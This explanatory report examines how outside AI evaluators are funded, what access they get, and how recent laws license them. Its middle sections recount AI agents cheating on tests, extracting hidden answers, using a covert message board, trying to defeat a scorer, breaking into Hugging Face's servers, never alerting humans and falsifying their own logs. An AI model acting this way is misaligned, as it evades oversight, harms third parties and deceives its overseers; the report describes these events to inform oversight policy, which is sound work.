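Two years is also a short time, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Even an honest auditor can't do much about a company that avoids the audit. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit report in a given year under either set of rules, and under the old rules the dirtiest plants seem to have been more likely to skip it.

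The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Enron and the American audit overseer

The United States tried a different remedy after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's largest accountancy firms. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

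Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, losing far more than Enron had ever paid it. But the threat of ruin may not deter auditors who think nobody will find out, or who personally collect the fees while the whole firm bears the risk.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This private nonprofit body decides which firms may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines those firms. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. In terms of the illustration, the Act raised the chance of detection, made penalties more likely and reduced the future income at stake.

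Companies still hire and pay their auditors, although the Act moved the decision from managers to a committee of the board. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined to require it. The oversight board's inspectors still find audits in which firms signed off accounts without enough evidence. These findings show that re-checking catches bad work, but not how much of that work is bad because the client pays the auditor.

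Credit ratings give more direct evidence about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment up front. After that, a borrower could no longer refuse to pay for a rating it disliked, but it could still take its next bond to a different agency.

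### Evaluators who depend on access

METR is stricter than most about taking money from AI companies. It says it takes no funding from them and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. CNBC (2026) reported that METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies in the form of tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use of a model.

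But METR still depends on the companies for access. Access could replace the $500,000 in the illustration, because an evaluator that charges no fee can still lose access after a harsh report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR has been unusually frank about how its reliance on AI companies affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its risk assessment of February and March 2026. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR says it allowed this partly because it relies on strong working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment,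 and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice. Letting companies withdraw silently is more worrying, because one that expected a bad result could have left, and the public would have seen only a report on the other three. All four stayed, and none had the right to approve the final public report. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

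A central pool like Gujarat's would not by itself solve this problem for AI companies, because they have no legal duty to submit to an audit. Gujarat's plants had that duty, so an auditor could give one plant a bad report without losing access to the next.

### Shares, jobs and a small profession

Individual evaluators also have financial interests. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many of the people qualified to assess AI models come from AI companies and may hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Assessors may also hope to work later for a company they are assessing. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and her team includes people who have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

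Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a company off the team that evaluates it. This works for shares, which people can declare, but less well for a job that someone hopes to get. An evaluator could ban its staff for a year or two from joining a company they had assessed, but that would make hiring, which is already difficult, even harder. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has said that METR is short of talent rather than money, even though some of its posts offered salaries of up to $503,000.

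Large consultancies have more staff but also more client relationships to protect. Accenture owns Faculty, which evaluates Anthropic, and also works with Anthropic to get other businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Of the current arrangements, this is the closest parallel to Enron, because Accenture could lose other income if Faculty upsets Anthropic. The parallel is not evidence about whether Faculty's findings will be honest, but it is a reason to make an evaluator's other contracts with the company public. A stricter rule would forbid those contracts, as American law now does for many services that financial auditors used to sell to the companies they audit.

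The small number of evaluators also limits what random assignment can do. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, there were 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants, and the work was routine enough for one firm to replace another. If only two or three groups can investigate how a frontier model behaves during training, choosing between them at random changes little. The companies and evaluators would also know that a regulator would hesitate to strike off one of these groups for a bad report.

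In a more realistic version, an independent body would choose an evaluator from a shortlist and appoint it for several years, and the company could not veto the choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI laboratory. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period so that they don't become too close to one company.

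Re-checks are harder to apply to AI. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. To repeat an AI evaluation fairly, a second team would need the exact version of the model the first team tested, with the same safeguards and a similar level of access, so developers would have to preserve those versions. Re-checking is feasible for a test with a clear score, such as how often a model breaks into a copy of a hospital network. It is much less feasible for a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developers, where two honest teams could disagree. Paying evaluators for accuracy makes sense only for tests with a clear score, because someone has to know the right answer.

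### Four ways to fund evaluators

**Client fees** are the simplest arrangement, and they grow with demand for evaluations. Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on its findings, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular result, but the company can still hire someone else next time. That loss of future work was the whole $300,000 cost of honesty in the illustration. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

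Outside investment can make an evaluator less dependent on any one client, at least for a while. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. But investors will eventually want a return, and if the evaluator's main customers are AI companies, it will again be under pressure to please them.

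**Philanthropy** lets an evaluator operate without its clients' money. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. METR lists foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among its supporters.

Donors can lose interest, and the public has no say in what they fund. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable, and too small, to support the whole field. Donors' opinions could also bias an evaluator. Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI, and Infobae reports criticism of METR's ties to the industry. A donor who already believes that AI is dangerous might prefer evaluators who find alarming results, so any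 bias could be against the companies as well as in their favour. There is no good evidence that this has happened at METR, but an evaluator with a few large donors should expect to be asked about it.

**Public grants** come from a body that voters can hold responsible. METR gets a little public money. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU. But public money brings political risk. A government that wants to attract AI companies could cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrassed them, and one that disliked a particular company could fund only the evaluators who criticised it. An evaluator paying ordinary public salaries would also struggle to compete for staff with METR, let alone with the companies. Grants over several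 years from a body that ministers don't control would reduce the political risk, but not the difference in pay.

**A levy** would make the companies pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large American public company. A yearly payment of $50 million would equal about 70 per cent of the donations that METR secured in its record half-year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. The companies and civil society would both have a say in how the fund was run.

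The fund is structured much like the central pool in Gujarat, so it has the best evidence behind it. Its weakness is that Koivula and Tlaie ask the companies to set it up voluntarily, with the industry's Frontier Model Forum bringing the founders together and providing the first money. A company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop contributing, and one that never joined would save money and avoid scrutiny. The Gujarat plants couldn't opt out, because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity if they didn't submit an audit.

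A statutory levy would close that gap, but it would require legislation, and the companies would no doubt lobby over who ran the fund. Anthropic has accepted part of the argument. When it announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it said, according to CNBC, that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Neither source would give an evaluator access to a company that refused it.

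## What the overseer may see and whom it may tell

An AI company can give an evaluator limited access, such as letting them send questions to a model, or broader access, such as opening its training records and letting them interview staff in private. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw often still needs the company's permission to tell anyone. If the company refuses either access or permission to disclose, the public learns little, regardless of who appointed or paid the evaluator.

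### What each kind of access can establish

With query access, often called black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads its responses. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which started much of the current debate, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only responses can miss failures their prompts don't trigger, and struggle to explain the failures they do see. They wanted auditors to examine a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves), along with the company's documentation, data and internal test results.

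Query access works best for showing that a model can do something. An evaluator who sees a model break into a copy of a hospital network doesn't need to look inside the model to know that it can. A failure is much less informative, because the prompts may have been poor or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports giving the European Commission deep access to models, points out that METR called its own evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model "not robust to sandbagging by the model". A refusal is ambiguous too, since a separate filter may have blocked an attack that the model could carry out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards as well, to find out how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

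Evaluators with access to a model's internals can retrain it briefly to see whether a hidden skill emerges, or look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. These checks give them better grounds for believing that a model that fails a task is unable to do it. But evaluators learn nothing about a model the company uses only in-house by closely studying a different one.

Training records help explain where a model's behaviour came from. They might show that the company had accidentally rewarded the model for getting round restrictions, or that the model had attacked hospital software during training, months before anyone tested for it. Records of computing use can reveal a training run the company never mentioned. These records can't show how managers responded to a warning.

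Evaluators need decision records and conversations with staff. A release checklist shows who approved the model, but an engineer may explain that nobody really followed it. People also misremember, and they may keep quiet if a manager is listening, so interviews are most useful when the evaluator can compare them with logs.

An auditor without broad access can assess what it examined correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might correctly conclude that a company's best-known product is safe while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit.

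### Four levels of assurance

Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his paper with colleagues sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The table shows what an auditor gets at each level, along with the paper's rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it could miss |
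|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safeguards | Skills that take expert effort to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, incident and decision records, interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
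| 3: high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related communications, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, physical inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

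At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. It could report that in three weeks of testing it found no sign that the model can break into hospital networks, but that result would be weak evidence about the company's other models and would soon be out of date.

A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to check that staff ran them as described. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one that customers use. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

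Level 3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditor can follow training runs and release decisions as they happen, someone other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very suspicious outsider would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes were extremely high.

At Level 4, which is for that outsider, auditors would take apart samples of computing hardware to look for tampering and pay employees who reported hidden computing power. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need this much assurance to trust each other to comply with an agreement, and that governments would probably have to take part.

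When the paper appeared in January 2026, level 1 was the highest level anyone had reached. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The levels are useful mainly for stopping a company from presenting a three-week test as an examination of the whole business. They are less useful for classifying real investigations, which can be deep in one respect and shallow in another, as METR's two reports on OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show.

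### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that comes closest to level 1. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without guardrails. It also shared the model's raw reasoning and answered METR's questions about risk in writing.

METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

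METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. At this level of access, METR relied partly on evidence from the company under review to make an important safety judgement.

OpenAI also controlled what METR could publish. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the report. METR said the two sides had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and that the review had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR considered the exercise a valuable step but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

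METR had said much the same about its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, those were informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By 2026 it could publish much more, but a lawyer at OpenAI could still have kept the most important paragraph from being published.

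In its June report, METR warned about relying on query access. It found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. But METR wrote that if later models appeared to behave better, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The June report does not mention them, and OpenAI may not have noticed them by then.

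### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

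OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started leaving messages in the store for others to find. Around 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. They held back from submitting them because, according to their written reasoning, they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

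The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort, and the agents searched its servers mainly for clues about the scorer. One agent found working login credentials on the internet on 10 July. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, got their own code running on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part. METR found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

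Most of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR's June evaluation had covered Sol, the model on sale, but even a perfect test of Sol would have missed the internal model behind most of the attack.

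### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee to investigate. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the question of whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were to have two days on site.

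OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts on that first visit and about 200 more later. Each transcript recorded everything an agent did and its reasoning. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell how much of the attack they were missing.

On a second visit in early August, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, whose contents OpenAI had also handed over, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

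The company then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one, and most of the rest to a likely author.

The larger dataset changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified their own records, so a report based on the original two days would have left this out. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

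The check worked because the investigators had two sets of records to compare. A regulator could require the same. A company would find it harder to hide part of an incident if it had to alter several records consistently, although in this case both sets came from OpenAI.

The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. They also had to request data from OpenAI rather than search its systems themselves. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although agents went on breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure after that date.

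According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but had neither the main model nor the training data. They could therefore explain what the agents did far better than why OpenAI had ended up with agents like these. A regulator deciding whether training could safely resume would mostly want to know why the agents turned out this way.

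### Legitimate secrets and disputed redactions

Some secrecy is necessary. A report that explained exactly how a model broke into hospital networks would help other attackers, as would instructions for making a biological weapon. Evaluators also have reason to keep some test questions private, because a developer could train its next model on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible by default, including enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. In its summary of the paper, the UK's AI Security Institute lists the exceptions as sensitive details such as weapons-related and hacking datasets and methods for getting round a model's safeguards.

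These exceptions are fairly easy to apply. A report can state that the model got into 14 out of 20 test networks without describing the method. An evaluator can usually protect customer data by publishing counts or removing names. Trade secrets cause most of the difficulty because they can also be evidence about risk, as the contract talks in October showed.

OpenAI's redactions to the Hugging Face report were mostly of this kind. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states with each such report whether it contains unexplained redactions that matter to the conclusions. It said there were none in the Hugging Face report or in its assessment of four companies earlier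 in the year. This safeguard is sensible and takes little effort, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and OpenAI made the final decision on what was published.

A neutral judge could make the final decision instead. American judges already do this under the Freedom of Information Act. When a government agency refuses to release a document, a judge can read it in private and decide whether the agency's reasons justify withholding it. For an AI audit, the company would mark the passages it wanted to remove and give a reason for each. A judge with technical advice would then decide whether a paraphrase could protect the secret without weakening the finding. The judge would need a short deadline, since a company could otherwise delay a damaging report by disputing every page.

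Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators quickly settle disputes over access, and that auditors assume missing evidence is unfavourable if a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditing has a milder rule, under which an accountant who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

Companies also worry about what happens to secrets once an evaluator has seen them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Evaluators can also work on the company's premises or on its computers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular reviews of who can see what, alerts that staff must resolve or escalate within 12 hours, and security tests at least once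 a year. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that runs an evaluation without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test to the company, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

### Publication, a confidential report or the board

Publication lets other experts check the findings, and lets customers, journalists and voters respond to them. It is slow when the company can comment first. For example, OpenAI sent feedback or edits on the Hugging Face report four times, and the report appeared more than six weeks after the attack ended. Evaluators also have to leave anything that would help an attacker out of the published version.

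A confidential report to a public authority can include everything, and the authority may be able to act before the company releases the model. But an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to make such a report unless the contract or a statute allows it. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the authority acted. If officials ignored a warning about hospital networks, patients might find out only after an attack. A duty to publish a summary later, or to brief a committee of the legislature, would reduce that risk.

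The company's board can act fastest, since directors can postpone a release the same afternoon, and the company has little reason to hide trade secrets from them. But directors answer to the company's owners, who may lose a lot of money from a delay, and they don't have to tell anyone outside the company what they decided. The White House Accord relies on oversight by the board.

A good scheme would use all three. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to directors, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a redacted version. In the hospital example, the board and the regulator would get the method of attack at once. The makers of the vulnerable hospital software would get enough detail to repair it. The public would learn what the model could do, and would get the technical details after the repair.

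### The terms evaluators want

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic published its tiers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These terms address the problems METR had encountered over the summer. Companies could still redact material, as long as readers could see that they had.

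The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions go further on publication and would leave editorial control entirely with the evaluator. The groups behind the two sets of terms have some ties. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1, an earlier standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

Evaluators have some power to enforce such terms if they all refuse to work without them. Such a joint refusal is difficult in a small profession that depends on companies for access, and a company could probably find someone willing to accept less. A law could make the terms compulsory for every developer. It would also have to specify who settles disputes, because a right to "private interviews" gives an evaluator little if the company can decide who is available.

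### Staff as a source

Employees often know which questions an evaluator should ask. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him in early October along with two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions.

The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company had told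 him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it declined to discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

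Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might share more with METR than company policy allowed, and do so because METR needed it. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and the three have an interest in their own version, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR. OpenAI did not name METR in its statement, but said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would keep working closely with independent safety organisations.

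The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which the three said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. Someone at OpenAI who is deciding whether to tell an assessor about a skipped safety test now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over information, but doesn't know what information the company allows employees to share.

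The law offers whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the United States Congress in 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report AI dangers to federal agencies or to Congress, and would bar companies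 from making them waive that right.

California's list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators. An employee who warned the attorney general that a model could break into hospital computer systems would have a claim if the company retaliated, but one who gave the same warning only to METR probably would not. If governments come to rely on outside evaluators, they could add accredited ones to the list and require them to guard trade secrets, as the evaluators already agree to do for the companies.

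## Private overseers backed by the state

A government without enough experts to inspect AI companies can decide which private bodies may inspect them, require companies to use one, and bar those that do the job badly. This goes further than relying on evaluators whom the companies invite in. California and Illinois both passed laws in 2026 that adopted only part of this design. Many of the American laws and bills call these bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

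### How a licensed market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out the idea in its fullest form. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They see two weaknesses in how governments approach AI. Legislatures struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough. If they leave the requirements to industry standards bodies, private parties end up making choices about values, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for faster innovation. Under a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of reaching them. It would work in five steps:

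1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. In the hospital example, it might require that a released model fail to break into copies of hospital networks in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts.
2. Private bodies apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several, so that they compete.
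3. The law obliges every developer to buy the services of a licensed body, and the developer chooses which one.
4. That body sets detailed requirements, checks the developer and penalises breaches. Hadfield and Clark expect it to invent new tools, such as software that continually samples a company's systems.
5. The government audits the private bodies and withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

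An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), already made the licence depend on continuing proof of results. The IVOs in recent American laws have a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. They check AI systems and report, but they don't write binding rules or punish anyone.

The power to revoke a licence gives the state strong leverage over a verifier with many clients. Suppose a verifier has ten clients that each pay $1 million a year, and one will leave unless it gets a pass it does not deserve. Refusing would cost the verifier $1 million a year, but losing its licence would cost $10 million. Granting the pass would therefore lose money on average if it carried more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence. For a verifier with only two clients, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. There are few frontier developers, so a verifier that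 specialised in them would have few clients and less reason to fear losing its licence.

The state also has to tell good verifiers from bad ones. It can do this by comparing outcomes for bank fraud or car accidents, which happen often, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lax verifier's clients have a 2 per cent chance. The strict verifier has about a 98 per cent chance of a clean record after five years, and the lax one has about a 90 per cent chance. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably renew both licences. To do better, it would have to judge the quality of the verifiers' tests, which requires much of the technical expertise the scheme was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every problem, and catastrophic risk looks like one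 of the problems they suit less well.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, think that enthusiasm for independent verification organizations (IVOs) has grown faster than the work of designing them. They want lawmakers, rather than the verifiers, to decide which systems need checking, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. They would also limit each finding to the version and use that the verifier examined. A model that drafts emails may need no outside check, but the same model probably does if an employer uses it to screen job applicants. They criticize current laws for concentrating on catastrophes and frontier companies and neglecting everyday uses such as hiring. Two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation business that could gain from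 a wider market, but they are right to limit the findings, since a verifier that approved a whole brand of models would clearly be claiming too much.

### What California signed

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The main one gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and propose their own tests and methods. The agency must be ready to act on conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

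However, SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The law also sets no outcome that a model has to achieve. California has therefore adopted the licensing from Hadfield and Clark's design, but not the required outcomes or the obligation to hire an overseer. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company.

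Developers may hire an IVO mainly because they fear being sued. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. For example, if a model broke into a hospital's computers, its developer could point to a favourable audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditor had missed the flaw.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have had a state commission write both minimum and more demanding standards for AI systems, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The agency must now consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill's official source was Fathom, the group that campaigns for licensed evaluators, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Supporters can reasonably treat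 the law as preparation for later mandates. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a simple test of what a model can do may not count. Registered auditors may not review their own work, so a firm that designs a company's controls cannot then assess them. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company during the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited.

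Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. The auditor must tell the company what it could not examine, but the law requires neither of them to publish the report. The agency can strike off an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

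### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that it was the first law in the country to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Under the act, the audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

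The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and check whether it has complied with the Act's main safety section, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. But the developer sets its own danger thresholds, and the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether they are strict enough. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The flaw in the hospital example would count only if the developer could foresee harm on that scale.

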